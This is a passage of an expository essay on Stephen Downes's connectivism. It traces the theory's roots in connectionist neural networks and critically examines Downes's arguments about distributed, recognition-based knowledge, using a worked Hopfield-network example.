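# Stephen Downes's connectivism and its reading of artificial neural networks

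## Connectionism and how Downes came to it

Stephen Downes, a Canadian philosopher and education technologist, founded connectivism with George Siemens, another Canadian who writes on education. This theory of knowledge and learning took shape around 2005. In *What Connectivism Is* (2007), Downes defined it as the thesis that "knowledge is distributed across a network of connections". To learn, on this view, is to become able to build such networks and find one's way around them. He means this literally. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France is, roughly, having a certain set of neural connections, with no sentence about Paris stored among them. A teacher therefore can't transfer knowledge to a learner, whose connections have to grow through practice, as muscles do.

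Most of this comes from connectionism, the approach in cognitive science that explains thought in terms of networks of simple connected units. Downes first encountered it as a graduate student in philosophy, about fifteen years before connectivism was named.

### How a connectionist network works

A connectionist network has units, which stand in for neurons, and connections, which stand in for synapses. Input units receive something from outside, say the brightness of one pixel. Output units carry the result, and hidden units lie in between. Every unit has an activation, a number for how strongly it is responding, and every connection has a weight, a number for its strength. To arrive at its own activation, a unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a simple function *f*, which might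 squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1 or set it to zero below some threshold:

$a_j = f\left(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\right)$

Suppose a unit has two inputs with activations of 1 and 0.5, over connections with weights of 0.8 and −0.6. The sum is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the unit comes on if its threshold is 0.4 and stays off if its threshold is 0.6. The negative weight makes the second input inhibitory, which means that the more active that input is, the less the unit responds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* concludes that, since all the units compute much the same function, what a network can do must depend mainly on its weights, and this is the point that matters for Downes.

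Learning, then, is a change of weights. The oldest rule for changing them is Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the units it joins are active together. If +1 means on and −1 means off, the rule is $\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,a_i a_j$, where η is a small number that sets the learning rate. The connection strengthens when the two units are in the same state and weakens when they are in opposite states. In *The Network Phenomenon*, a doctoral proposal written in 1990 and put online in 2009, Downes (2009) argued that the Hebb rule fails in networks of more than two layers, and that a two-layer network cannot compute an "exclusive or", where the output should come on if exactly one of two inputs is on. If either input alone can push the output over its threshold, both together will push it further over. A hidden unit that responds only to both inputs at once, and inhibits the output,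 solves the problem, but the network then needs a way to set the weights on either side of that unit.

In backpropagation, the trainer shows the network an example, compares the output with the desired one and computes an error *E*. Every weight then changes slightly in the direction that lowers the error, $\Delta w = -\eta\,\partial E/\partial w$. Nobody can state the desired activation of a hidden unit, so the method carries the output error backwards along the connections and assigns each hidden unit a share according to how strongly it fed the outputs that were wrong. After some hundreds of thousands of repetitions, the network may also do well on examples that were not used in training. Backpropagation needs a teacher who knows the right answers, which seems awkward for a theory of how people learn from the world. Downes replied that experience can serve as the teacher, since a wrong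 response may hurt.

NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to pronounce English text, is a good early example of distributed representation. It first produced noise, then something like babbling, and eventually pronounced text fairly well, including text from outside its training set. Researchers who examined its hidden units found that vowels and consonants each had a characteristic pattern of activity across all the units, rather than a unit of their own. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls the opposite scheme, with one unit for each thing, local representation, and remarks that its naturalness had led many people to assume it was the best scheme.

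The established view of the mind, by contrast, was based on symbols. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence, had proposed in 1976 that a physical symbol system (a machine that stores symbols and builds and alters structures of them by rule) has what general intelligence requires, and that nothing else does. The philosopher Jerry Fodor similarly argued that thinking operates on sentence-like symbols in the brain, which he called the language of thought. For Fodor, a person who thinks that John loves Mary has a structure in the head with a part for John, a part for loving and a part for Mary, and the meaning of the whole follows from the parts and their arrangement. In NETtalk, no part of the pattern for a vowel means anything by itself, which is why people call such representation subsymbolic.

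Many connectionists accepted networks but kept the symbols, treating the network as the hardware on which a symbol processor runs. Downes has never taken this view. In *Response to Dron* (2014), he placed himself with the philosophers Paul Churchland and Stephen Stich and wrote that "connectionist mechanisms are literally how we learn".

### From a point of grammar to a doctoral proposal

Downes's first published papers, "Why Equi Fails" and "Conditional Variability", date from 1987–88 and concern language. ("Equi" is linguists' shorthand for a rule that deletes an understood subject, as in "John wants to leave", where John is also the one leaving.) Both papers suggest that content alone does not fix meaning and that context helps to do so. Downes later explained the point with a stock example of Noam Chomsky's, "visiting relatives can be fun". The grammar leaves open who visits whom, and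 the listener works it out from the situation. Downes concluded that thought is subsymbolic, meaning that people reach conclusions without first putting them into any code. One ambiguous sentence is weak support for that conclusion, because a symbol processor can also use context if somebody encodes it as more symbols. But the conclusion does show what he was looking for when he came across neural networks.

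He found much of it at a conference on connectionism at Simon Fraser University in Vancouver on 16 and 17 February 1990. Downes lists among the participants Geoffrey Hinton and David Rumelhart, who had done much to popularize backpropagation, along with Churchland and the linguist George Lakoff. The footnotes to his proposal cite several of the talks. Hinton spoke about a network that could learn without a teacher if it had a built-in requirement for coherence, and Lakoff spoke about connectionist semantics. Jeff Elman had trained a network to predict the next word in a sentence and found that words clustered by the contexts they appear in. Downes wrote the first draft of the proposal that summer at the Edmonton Folk Festival.

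In *The Network Phenomenon: Empiricism and the New Connectionism*, Downes argued that connectionism vindicates classical empiricism, the doctrine that all knowledge comes from experience. He had David Hume and John Stuart Mill in mind. The usual picture of cognition had three levels: the hardware, the rules that run on it, and the data. Downes removed the rules as a separate level. In his account, the hardware works by association, and the rules of logic and grammar belong with the data, as summaries of what people have observed. He held that such rules describe thinking rather than govern it, since otherwise nobody could break them. In his simple model of association, if dogs are similar to cats and dogs go with fur, then cats go with fur. The same step applies to anything a network can encode, for example with "cat" as 1101, "dog" as 1100 and "fur" as 0001, where each digit is a unit that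 is on or off.

The obvious objection is that association is too weak to account for what people know and do. Downes divided such objections into two kinds. When critics claimed that people know something association could never teach them, such as a universal and necessary truth, he took the sceptical position and denied that they know it. He took on the harder task of showing how a network could do the things people plainly can do.

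Downes started from a network that James McClelland and Rumelhart had built around two fictional gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Its visible units stand for properties: names, age bands, occupations, levels of schooling and gangs. Units of the same kind inhibit one another, so usually only one age band or occupation stays active. A hidden layer has one unit per person, with excitatory connections to that person's properties. Switching on "burglar", "in 20s" and "high school" sends activation through a hidden unit to the name "Jake", often even when the description is incomplete or partly wrong. Switching on "Jets" activates the hidden units for every Jet, which then activate their properties until one unit in each group suppresses the others. The remaining active units describe a stereotypical Jet, perhaps a pusher in his twenties with a high-school education, who may not match any actual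 member of the gang.

Downes held that the gang network's hidden unit for Jake contains nothing and that the knowledge about Jake is in the unit's connections. He called this distributed representation. By Hinton and colleagues' definition, though, a scheme with one unit per person is local. Spreading knowledge over many connections is different from spreading activity over many units, and NETtalk does the second in a way that the gang network's hidden layer does not. Downes tended to conflate the two in 1990, which matters because the arguments against a language of thought rely mostly on spread-out activity.

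Downes explained categories with the same mechanism. Suppose a category unit has connections to the first three of six feature units and none to the rest, which he wrote as 111xxx. An abstraction is a pattern with many x's. An input of 111 activates the category unit fully. An input of 110 activates it two thirds as strongly, which may still be enough if no other category fits better. So no single feature is necessary for membership, and some members are better examples than others. A robin activates the "bird" unit more strongly than a penguin does, which makes the robin a prototype.

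Downes defended what philosophers call the picture theory, on which at least some mental representations resemble images more than sentences. The standard evidence came from Roger Shepard's experiments on mental rotation, in which people took longer to compare two objects the further they had to turn one of them mentally. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn answered that a calculation repeated degree by degree would also take longer. Downes conceded the point and turned to evidence from the brain. Cells in one layer of the visual cortex are laid out like the retina, and cells for hearing are arranged by pitch. He also cited work on kittens in which interfering with the eyes early in life changed the wiring of the visual cortex, as evidence that experience alters the brain's physical structure. These findings are good evidence about the senses, but they are little evidence about beliefs or grammar.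 Downes's only argument for extending them was that there is "no a priori reason" why beliefs and grammar should not work the same way.

Downes discussed inference last, using the example of an alien who looks rather like a bird and steps off a spaceship. The sight activates a good part of the onlooker's bird pattern, the bird unit activates "flight", and the onlooker expects the alien to fly without having applied any rule. Downes thought that logic works this way too. A student learns to argue from "if A then B" and "A" to "B" by seeing cases (if I am in Edmonton then I am in Alberta; I am in Edmonton; so I am in Alberta) and then produces arguments that resemble them. If so, people taught logic by examples should do better than people taught by rules. In the experiments he knew of, which John Holland and colleagues had described, the two groups did about equally well, and teaching with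 both methods gave the best results. Downes judged this inconclusive because the subjects were college students, for whom a rule may already serve as one more example. He may be right, but the experiments did not support his prediction.

Logicians judge an inference by whether it preserves truth. Downes proposed judging it by "relevant similarity" instead. On this view, a generalisation fails when the sample is not similar enough to the whole, and an argument succeeds when its form resembles that of arguments that succeeded before. What counts as relevant depends on how the particular network settles. He might have said that it is harder to determine which inferences a network *should* draw than which it *will* draw, because a badly trained network settles just as firmly as a good one.

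Connectionism is compatible with both empiricism and nativism, which is another reason to doubt that any of this vindicates empiricism. Networks that start from random weights and learn real skills are encouraging for an empiricist. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a network can also start from weights that evolution has already biased, so that some knowledge requires little or no learning.

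Downes's plans for the rest of his doctorate included writing his own cheap connectionist program for the IBM XT. He also wanted to rework the concept of knowledge, and his ideas about it contain the beginnings of connectivism. In the closing part, he wrote that he would like to call an item of knowledge "a stable pattern of activation", one that tends not to change as the input varies, and he quoted the computer scientist Jerome Feldman: "you do not have a store of knowledge, you are your knowledge."

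Downes's committee rejected his proposal in the autumn of 1990. The only account available here is his own, in *TNP: 20 Years On* (Downes, 2009). He says the members found the idea of non-propositional thought ridiculous, told him the project would be beyond him anyway, and steered him towards a thesis on mental content, which his proposal said did not exist. He wrote them thirty pages on it within a couple of weeks, lost heart, and wrote a private diatribe called "Trash Fodor" against Fodor's *Psychosemantics*, a book the committee admired. He then moved to a cabin in northern Alberta, taught logic and worked on his computer, and he never received the PhD.

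### The systematicity objection

Fodor also helped raise the objection that connectionists of those years found hardest to answer. In 1988 he and Pylyshyn pointed out that certain mental abilities occur together. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary", for example, can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this systematicity. It is what one would expect if thoughts are built from reusable parts, because both sentences use the same three parts and the same rule of combination. A network, however, can learn to recognise one of the sentences and not the other. In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that a network may well turn out to be systematic, but that its design explains why human thought is systematic everywhere only if it guarantees systematicity. A connectionist could provide that guarantee by building a symbol processor out of units and connections, but the explanation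 would then lie in the symbols.

"John loves Mary" does appear in Downes's proposal, but in a separate argument about grammatical rules. He borrowed an example to show that these rules allow too much, since "Mary is loved by John" is fine but "Pizza is loved by John" is odd. His answer to Fodor was a general reply to every claim that association cannot produce some human capacity. He argued that people form prototypes from repeated encounters with similar things, then handle new cases by analogy with those prototypes. A speaker who has heard many sentences has prototype sentences, and she makes a new one by activating a prototype together with the concepts she wants to express. Because the new sentence resembles the old ones, her behaviour looks as though it follows a rule.

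This explains how a person *could* get from "John loves Mary" to "Mary loves John", but the challenge was to show that she must be able to. The mechanism also has no way to record who loves whom. Downes proposed that words belong to one sentence when their units all feed the same higher unit, but these two sentences contain the same words.

Other philosophers found better replies. David Chalmers noted in 1993 that if no neural network could be systematic, then people could not be systematic, because the brain is a neural network. Several others observed that symbol systems do not guarantee systematicity either. A programmer can write rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". I think this is the decisive point against the strict form of the objection.

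That leaves the empirical question of whether networks learn to recombine parts they were trained on separately. João Loula, Marco Baroni and Brenden Lake tested this in 2018. They trained recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier states back in as they process a sequence, on commands in a tiny language with words such as "jump", "left" and "around" ("jump around left" calls for four left jumps). The networks correctly carried out "jump around right", which was not in their training. They did very badly on commands longer, or even shorter, than those they had trained on.

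The small networks of 2018 are a poor guide to what networks can do now. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a long series of invented languages so that it practised combining new words. It then recombined unfamiliar words about as systematically as human volunteers did, though it still failed on sequences longer than any it had practised. Large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text, routinely handle swaps like John and Mary. So the claim that a network cannot do this without a hand-built symbol processor has not held up. Fodor and McLaughlin's narrower complaint has held up better, because the training made the difference in the 2023 experiment. Downes can accept that, since an empiricist should welcome the idea that learners pick up systematic thinking from experience.

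### Siemens's paper

About five years after he gave up the doctorate, Downes began writing again, now mostly about online learning and still drawing on the network ideas of 1990. Siemens (2005) gave the theory its name in *Connectivism*, a paper that first circulated at the end of 2004. It argued that the three standard theories of learning had all arisen before technology changed how people learn. Behaviourists study changes in behaviour, cognitivists treat the mind as an information processor, and constructivists have learners build their own understanding. Siemens objected that all three place learning inside a person. He argued that there is now so much knowledge, and it goes out of date so fast, that people must often act on things they have never learned themselves. He therefore put more weight on being able to reach the right source, writing that "the pipe is more important than the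 content within the pipe."

The networks in this paper are rarely neural. Siemens drew on chaos theory, self-organisation, Albert-László Barabási's work on how well-connected nodes attract more connections, and the sociology of weak ties, the loose acquaintances through whom people often find jobs. His nodes can be people, fields, ideas or communities. The references include none of the connectionists Downes had gone to hear in Vancouver. The closest reference is a 1997 paper by Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais on latent semantic analysis, which derives word meanings from statistics about which words occur in which texts. Siemens quoted it for the idea that a learner can gain far more from a great many weak relations together than from any one of them.

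Two of Siemens's principles bear directly on networks. One is that learning is a process of connecting specialised nodes or information sources. The other, which sounds more striking today, is that learning "may reside in non-human appliances". This second principle is less clear than it looks, because Siemens defined learning as "actionable knowledge" that can reside in an organisation or a database, but wrote a few paragraphs later that knowledge in a database must reach the right people in the right context before it qualifies as learning. Christina Hendricks, in *Connectivism–Siemens' arguments*, took the principle to mean only that appliances help people to make connections and to store what they need not remember. Speaking as a philosopher, she also wanted a fuller argument for counting her links to websites and other people as part of what she knows. Siemens did not have one in 2005,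 and he did not claim that a machine could learn by itself in the way NETtalk had.

Downes immediately welcomed Siemens's paper as a substantial contribution. He saw in it most of what he had been advocating as learning networks, now presented as a theory of learning itself. He suggested two changes. He wanted more emphasis on learners directing a decentralised process for themselves, and where Siemens wrote of the ability to see connections, he would have written *patterns* of connections. The second change is small, but it reflects his connectionism. When Siemens later presented a history of connectivism, Downes remarked that it read like "a completely different family tree".

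According to Kop and Hill's *Connectivism* (2008), the discussion between Downes and Siemens drew growing attention among bloggers during 2005, and people began to argue over whether connectivism was a learning theory at all. In 2008 Downes and Siemens taught an open online course on connectivism, which many people count as the first massive open online course (MOOC). By then Downes had given the theory his own philosophical foundations, first in *An Introduction to Connective Knowledge* (2005) and then at greater length in "Learning Networks and Connective Knowledge" (2006).

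## Knowledge as a pattern of connections: the 2006 argument

In *Learning Networks and Connective Knowledge* (2006), Downes set out to replace cognitivism, his name for the theory of knowledge that he saw behind most online and distance teaching. In his account, cognitivists take everyday talk of beliefs and desires literally. If a student believes that Paris is the capital of France, then something in her head matches that sentence one to one. Downes calls this "brain writing", and Fodor's language of thought is its best-developed version. Combined with communication theory, in which information flows through a channel from a sender to a receiver, this view makes teaching a matter of getting the teacher's sentence into the student's head. Downes found this picture in the work of Michael Moore, a theorist of distance education, who wanted more interaction to close the gap in which a teacher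 and a remote learner may misunderstand each other. Downes compared this to a checksum, a short code that computers use to confirm that a message arrived intact.

This combines several views under one name. A person can think that people have beliefs without thinking that beliefs are sentences in the brain. Fodor is also an odd source of support for the idea that teachers hand over content, since he held that the materials of thought are innate. Downes compares Fodor's view to a sculptor's claim that the statue was already in the rock. Downes nevertheless expected all of these views to fail together, so it helps to note which one each of his arguments challenges.

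Downes's alternative is connectionism, which he describes as an emergentist theory of mind. Physical causes still link teacher and learner, but the content of a sentence doesn't match any one state of the brain. What people call a belief is a pattern that depends on physical states but isn't identical to them, and different collections of physical states can have the same pattern. Downes drew his evidence mainly from Randall O'Reilly, who builds neural network models of brain areas. According to O'Reilly, these areas differ more in the kind of computation they do than in the subject matter they deal with, and the synapses that encode any given memory are spread throughout the system. Downes was less careful in listing Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert among the connectionists, since their book *Perceptrons* (1969) is famous for proving what simple networks cannot do.

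### What it takes to know that Paris is the capital of France

Downes drew five conclusions about knowledge and explained them with the same fact about Paris. He had already covered all five in an August 2005 talk, which he reprinted in *Connectivism and Connective Knowledge* (2012), a collection of his essays.

Downes calls knowledge *subsymbolic*, meaning that having the words and having the knowledge are different things. In a later essay from the collection, he says that he could repeat on a test that Paris is the capital of France and still not know it. He would know it if he went to Paris when he wanted to see the president of France. He mentions travellers who had learned that Sydney is in Australia, booked tickets to Sydney, and failed to notice that they were flying to Canada. People can also have knowledge without the words, as when a good darts player knows how to throw but can't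 explain it.

Knowledge is also *distributed*, since no single item in the brain is the belief about Paris, and *interconnected*, because a neuron that takes part in this belief may also take part in "My dog is named Fred". *An Introduction to Connective Knowledge* gave a simplified version in which a few small elements together make up the meaning of "Paris", and some of them also help to make up "plaster". Downes's 2005 talk had explained interconnection differently, saying that nobody can understand the sentence about Paris without knowing that countries have capitals. Fodor could accept that beliefs depend on one another in this way, but he would have to dispute the claim that they share neurons.

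When Downes calls knowledge *personal*, he means that one person's belief about Paris is literally different from another's. He asked his audience who had thought of plaster when they heard "Paris", and who had thought of Hilton. A few hands went up each time. This is good evidence that people's associations differ, but it doesn't show that their beliefs do, because two people could have the same sentence in their heads and connect it to different memories.

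Finally, knowledge is *emergent*. Downes compares it to Donald Duck on a television screen, where the viewer sees a duck but there is only an arrangement of pixels. Because no standard set of connections corresponds to the belief about Paris, he concludes that the knowledge is the recognition of a pattern in the connections, or in the person's behaviour, and is not in the connections themselves.

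### Two patterns in the same connections

A small network makes some of this concrete. The example is an illustration and not Downes's own, though networks of this kind have been well known since the physicist John Hopfield described them in 1982. It has eight units, each either on (+1) or off (−1), and it stores two patterns:

$A = (+,+,+,+,-,-,-,-)$

$B = (+,+,-,-,+,+,-,-)$

Every unit has a connection to every other unit and none to itself. To get the weight between two units, multiply their values in *A*, multiply their values in *B*, and add the products:

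$w_{ij} = A_iA_j + B_iB_j$

This is the Hebbian rule applied once to each pattern, with a learning rate of 1. Units 1 and 2 match in both patterns, so the weight between them is 2. Units 1 and 7 differ in both, so their weight is −2. Units 1 and 3 match in *A* and differ in *B*, so the two products cancel and their weight is zero. Of the network's 28 connections, 12 have a weight of 2 or −2 and the other 16 have a weight of zero.

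Now give the network *A* with its first unit flipped, (−,+,+,+,−,−,−,−). Unit 1 receives 2 from unit 2, another 2 each from units 7 and 8 (a weight of −2 times an activation of −1), and nothing from the rest, so its input is 6. The inputs to all eight units are

$6,\ 2,\ 6,\ 6,\ -6,\ -6,\ -2,\ -2$

If each unit takes the sign of its input, the result is *A*, with the error repaired.

The network has no separate record of *A*. Each of the 12 working connections gets half its weight from *A* and half from *B*, so removing *A*'s connections would also remove *B*'s. This is what "distributed" and "interconnected" mean here. Repairing the pattern is what Downes means by recognition. A network already organised by past input responds to part of a pattern as though the whole were there. His example is a reader who sees half of a letter E and reads an E.

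Knowledge can be spread out and still be definite. Anyone who has the 12 weights can work out that the network settles on *A*, on *B*, or on the exact opposite of either, so *A* is present in the weights and does not exist only for an onlooker.

### The argument from context

Downes thought that an empirical test of whether knowledge is sensitive to context could decide between the two theories. He argued that what people know, down to the meanings of words and the causes of events, depends on context, while symbolic representations "would not be, could not be, context sensitive". He concluded that such knowledge does not consist of stand-alone symbolic representations. He had been blunter in the 2005 talk, saying that the traditional picture "can't be true".

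The claim that meaning depends on context has respectable support. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that a word's meaning depends on how a community of speakers uses it. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a native speaker say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. No observation will settle whether the word means "rabbit" or, in Downes's version, a manifestation of the speaker's ancestor. George Lakoff added that cultures categorize things differently.

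Some of the other writers Downes cites support his argument less well. Norwood Russell Hanson observed that a police officer will blame an accident on speed, a planner on the design of the road and a driver on poor visibility. Bas van Fraassen made a similar point about explanation, which Downes illustrates with roses. They are growing here because somebody planted them, because somebody fertilised them, or because chlorophyll turns sunlight into glucose. But all three statements can be true at once, and a gardener can know them all. Which one answers the question depends on the context, but the context doesn't change what the gardener knows.

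Wittgenstein is also an awkward ally for Downes. He put meaning in the shared practice of a community, whereas Downes holds that each person's knowledge is literally different. A year earlier, Downes had written that Wittgenstein was "strictly speaking, wrong" to deny that a private language is possible. Downes said that he had many private words himself, but declined to share them because they would stop being private. Still, his premise that a word's meaning depends on context is hard to deny.

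The problem with "could not be" is that a symbol can be sensitive to context. "I" is a symbol, and it refers to a different person depending on who says it. "Here" refers to a different place depending on where the speaker is. The philosopher David Kaplan explained that such a word has a constant rule ("I" refers to whoever is speaking), and that the rule and the context together determine what the word refers to.

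Downes could reasonably reply that "I" is a special case, because its rule is short and nobody has written down the rules for everything that "Paris" might bring to mind. But this would replace a claim of impossibility with a conjecture that the rules are too many or too messy to write, which needs evidence about how people process words.

Context can also resolve an ambiguity while a listener is interpreting the words, as in the visiting relatives example. Fodor's language of thought is not English, so a listener may first work out whether "Paris" means the city or the heiress and then think with a different inner symbol in each case.

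Representations don't have to be symbols either. A vector, or list of numbers, can represent a word as it occurs in a particular sentence, so that "Paris" gets one list in "a flight to Paris" and another in "plaster of Paris". In Elman's word-predicting network, which Downes knew about in 1990, the activity of the hidden units for a given word similarly varied with the words before it. These are representations in the ordinary connectionist sense, and they change with context.

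The argument supports a narrower conclusion than Downes wanted. It counts against the view that knowing about Paris means having one fixed token whose meaning doesn't depend on its surroundings. It doesn't refute a careful language-of-thought theory, or count against the everyday idea that people have beliefs.

### Whether anything in the head stands for anything

Downes's own evidence raises a further difficulty. O'Reilly's models contain distributed representations, and in 2006 Downes approvingly quoted a definition of these in which meaning arises from the interaction of a set of units. Read that way, the paper rejects sentence-like representations but keeps distributed ones. Downes also quoted a passage that credits the prefrontal cortex with "computer-like features" that help the brain handle symbolic information, which is a significant concession to the opposing view.

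Downes later ruled out this reading. In *My Viva* (2015), which gives the answers he would have offered at the doctoral examination he never sat, he says that distributed representations "are not representations at all". The pattern that becomes active when someone thinks of a couch doesn't stand for couches or for the word "couch". He compares it to the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond, which are not about the stone. The pattern for "dog" runs through the same connections and overlaps with the one for "couch", so one thought may set off the other. The overlap on its own is an abstraction, perhaps that dogs like sleeping on couches, or perhaps only that both are things. Downes considers this inference and generalisation, even though nothing in it refers to anything.

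The analogy with ripples is weaker than it looks, because nothing in the pond uses the information they carry about the stone, such as where it went in. The couch pattern tends to become active when there is a couch around, and it helps its owner sit down without falling. Many philosophers would say that something which tracks couches and guides behaviour towards them represents couches, whatever it is made of. Downes also points out that no two people have the same pattern and that even one person's pattern changes over time, but different patterns could still represent the same thing, just as two maps of Paris can differ in every line. The context argument doesn't establish this stronger view either, since it concerned symbols that stand alone.

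### To know is to be unable not to know

Downes replaces inner sentences with a simple idea, that to know something is to be unable not to know it. His favourite example is Waldo, the man in the striped shirt whom children hunt for in crowded drawings. A child may at first see only a crowd, but once she has found Waldo, she can't look at the page without seeing him. Downes also describes spotting one's mother among the people at a train station. He thinks earlier meetings have built up a pattern of connections, which the sight of her activates, so one recognises her whether one wants to or not. In his view, nobody does this by running through a list of features or drawing a conclusion.

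In 2023, Downes distinguished three formulations of knowledge that he had reached in turn. He started with the inability not to know, then asked what lay behind it and arrived at recognition, and finally arrived at the connections that make recognition possible. In *Knowledge as Recognition*, an essay for a high-school philosophy class, Downes (2014) contrasted the second formulation with the textbook definition of knowledge as justified true belief. He attributed knowledge to what Hume called custom and habit.

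This account handles some things better than the textbook view of knowledge as justified belief. A baby can know its mother without having any propositions to believe. Knowledge also comes in degrees, as it seems to in life, because connections can strengthen over years of practice until a skill feels as natural as walking. Downes says that on the textbook view, a person who has the justification knows the thing and can't later know it more.

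It is less clear that everything people know works like finding Waldo. Someone who checks a long proof, or works out from a timetable that the last train has gone, comes to know something without any moment of recognition. Downes would say that each step is a small act of recognition, trained by practice. He may be right, but his account then depends entirely on how the steps fit together, which was also the weak point of his 1990 treatment of systematicity.

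### A third kind of knowledge, and who perceives it

In *An Introduction to Connective Knowledge*, Downes had presented knowledge of connections as a third kind of knowledge, alongside knowledge of qualities (the apple is red) and of quantities (there are twenty children in the yard). He considers two things connected when they interact. Downes being taller than Fred is a relation, but it doesn't involve either man affecting the other, so he counts it as a quality. A poll showing how he and Janet will vote gives a quantity. If Janet votes as she does because he told her to, the two are connected, and knowing this is connective knowledge.

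The example is clear, but it illustrates ordinary knowledge of causes, which philosophers have long discussed and which is easy to state in a sentence. In notes for his 2008 course, Downes distinguished two senses of "connective knowledge". One is knowledge *of* networks, as when a chemist knows that coal and diamond consist of the same carbon atoms connected differently. The other is knowledge that a network itself acquires when experience changes its connections. In this second sense, connective knowledge can't be a third kind beside the others, because in Downes's theory knowing that the apple is red is also a pattern of connections.

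Downes also held that a pattern needs a perceiver. When dominoes topple in a row, an observer sees a wave, which Downes regards as the observer's interpretation of the falling pieces. A picture of Richard Nixon is a picture of Nixon only for somebody who has heard of him. Similarly, an examiner has to recognise from a student's behaviour that she knows the capital of France, and this recognition depends partly on the examiner. In the abstract of a conference talk, Downes went as far as to say that knowledge "exists only insofar as it is recognized to exist".

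This helped him distinguish his theory from Siemens's. In a post quoted on an Athabasca University site, Downes says that in Siemens's theory a single network can extend from the brain into computers and other people, whereas in his own, one network recognises patterns in another.

Taken literally, though, the claim leads to a regress. If a pattern in one person's brain is knowledge only when somebody recognises it, then that recognition, also a pattern in a brain, needs its own recogniser. Downes's 2023 account avoids this by treating the activation of the pattern as the recognition, and he says outright that knowledge is nothing but the connections. The eight units likewise settle on *A* whether or not anyone is looking. The 2023 account is better, but it gives up the 2006 claim that knowledge isn't in the connections. It lets the student know the capital of France without a perceiver,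 who matters instead for *crediting* her with that knowledge, as the examiner does.

### Confident error

Downes wrote that whether something counts as knowledge, rather than mere belief or speculation, "depends less on the state of the world" than on how strong the connections are. The hardest problem for this account is that a person with a fixed delusion also has strong connections, and so can't help "knowing" something false.

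The small network shows how easily this happens. Suppose the pattern is *A* again, but units 3, 4 and 5 have the wrong sign, so the network receives (+,+,−,−,+,−,−,−). The inputs are now 6, 6, −2, −2, 2, 6, −6 and −6, and their signs give *B*. Ignoring the signs, there are five 6s and three 2s, just as there were when the network got *A* right. *B* is a sensible answer because the damaged input looks more like *B*, but it is still wrong, and the strength of the response doesn't reveal the mistake.

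In 2017 Downes considered a case of this sort, in which the woman at the station is an alien disguised as the traveller's mother. He replied that "your knowledge is not at fault", because the traveller does know what his mother looks like. But that is different from knowing that *this* woman is his mother, which the traveller thought he knew and didn't. Even knowing what his mother looks like depends on the world, because the pattern has to fit the real mother. And if patterns don't stand for anything, as Downes had said two years earlier, it is hard to see what this one could fit.

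Downes had addressed the problem more directly in 2007, in the second of two essays called "How Do You Know?". He says there that coming to know something and telling truth from falsehood are separate processes, and that the first doesn't guarantee the second. He admits that constant repetition can stand in for experience, which is how propaganda works. He also describes people who have been told to expect pollution in a river if the nearby plant is at fault. When they see pollution, they blame the plant, and so come to "know" something untrue. Yet the essay ends by declaring that "it is knowledge that guarantees truth", which can't be right if people can know what is false.

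The simplest repair is to read Downes as explaining conviction, or how something becomes so much a part of a person that she can't see past it. That is plausible as psychology, and it fits his remark in 2017 that the neural account explains how people know but does not justify what they know. Most philosophers would require more before calling the result knowledge, perhaps that the belief be true or that it come from a process that is usually right.

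Downes wrote in 2005 that "nothing guarantees truth", and he traced error to the same filling-in of partial patterns that makes recognition possible. He looked for protection against error in competition between patterns, not in the individual connection. In a healthy brain, he thought, many possible patterns contend for the same input, so no single impulse can sweep through unchecked. He believed that a society could arrange its connections to do the same.

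## Learning in brains, communities and machines

A society can guard against error the way a brain does only if the two are relevantly alike. Downes thinks they are, because both are networks and all networks learn. In *Connectivism* (2022), a paper that shares its title with Siemens's, he says that a connection exists between two entities when a change of state in one can cause a change of state in the other. Learning is then a change in the network. The network may gain or lose entities, its connections may form, break, strengthen or weaken, or the properties of its entities or connections may change. These definitions aren't specific to neurons, so the entities could be people, computers or starlings in a flock.

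Downes demonstrates the idea with metronomes. Several metronomes stand on a board that rests on two drink cans, and they are started at different moments. Each swing pushes the board slightly, and the board's movement speeds up or slows down the others. After a while they all tick together, although no single metronome controls the others. Downes calls this self-organisation, and says it is how mere connection becomes something people would recognise as learning.

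The metronomes have connections by his definition, but it is hard to see what they have learned. The board and the cans are the same at the end as at the start, and only the metronomes' states have changed, meaning where each one is in its swing. If somebody stops the metronomes and restarts them at random, they will take about as long to fall into step as they did the first time. In the eight-unit network described earlier, learning happened when the two patterns set the weights, and settling on *A* afterwards was recall. Downes could count a metronome's position as one of its properties, but then any change in a network would be learning.

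### Whether the definition lets in too much

Even without that, the definition is very broad. When a wire corrodes, the connection between a switch and a lamp weakens, so by this definition the circuit has learned something. A stroke that removes neurons and connections from a brain would also count as learning, though most people would call it a loss of learning. Jon Dron, a professor of computing at Athabasca University, similarly argued in *More on Connectivism* (2014) that if self-organising networks learn, then so do thermostats, traffic and galaxies. He rather liked this way of looking at the universe, but he thought Downes meant something more precise.

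Later in the 2022 paper, Downes narrows learning to the changes that perception and experience make to a network's connections, which excludes the corroded wire and the stroke. He also wants a network to respond "appropriately" to what it meets, and this requires a standard that doesn't follow from the definition of a connection. The designer of an artificial network sets the standard by choosing which error to reduce. For a society, Downes would look at crime rates, health and happiness, which are sensible measures, but someone has to choose them too.

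Downes's favourite example of a society that knows something is the Boeing 747. In 2006 he argued that nobody knows how to make one fly from London to Toronto, because no single person could design the aircraft, make its engines and tyres, take off, navigate, look after the passengers and land. The knowledge is spread over a network of people, and the flight can happen only because of the connections between them.

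The answer that nobody knows how to fly a 747 to Toronto depends on counting the plane's manufacture as part of the task, since a pilot could otherwise say that she knows how. If manufacture is included, Downes is right that the network can do something none of its members can. An airline can also replace its staff one at a time and keep flying the route, which suggests that some of the know-how belongs to the organisation.

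But knowledge is distributed differently in a network like NETtalk, where a single unit means little by itself. A tyre engineer knows a great deal about tyres that perhaps nobody else involved knows, which is closer to what Hinton called local representation. So the 747 example shows that people can divide up a task, but it is little evidence that societies store knowledge the way brains do.

### Four ways to form a connection

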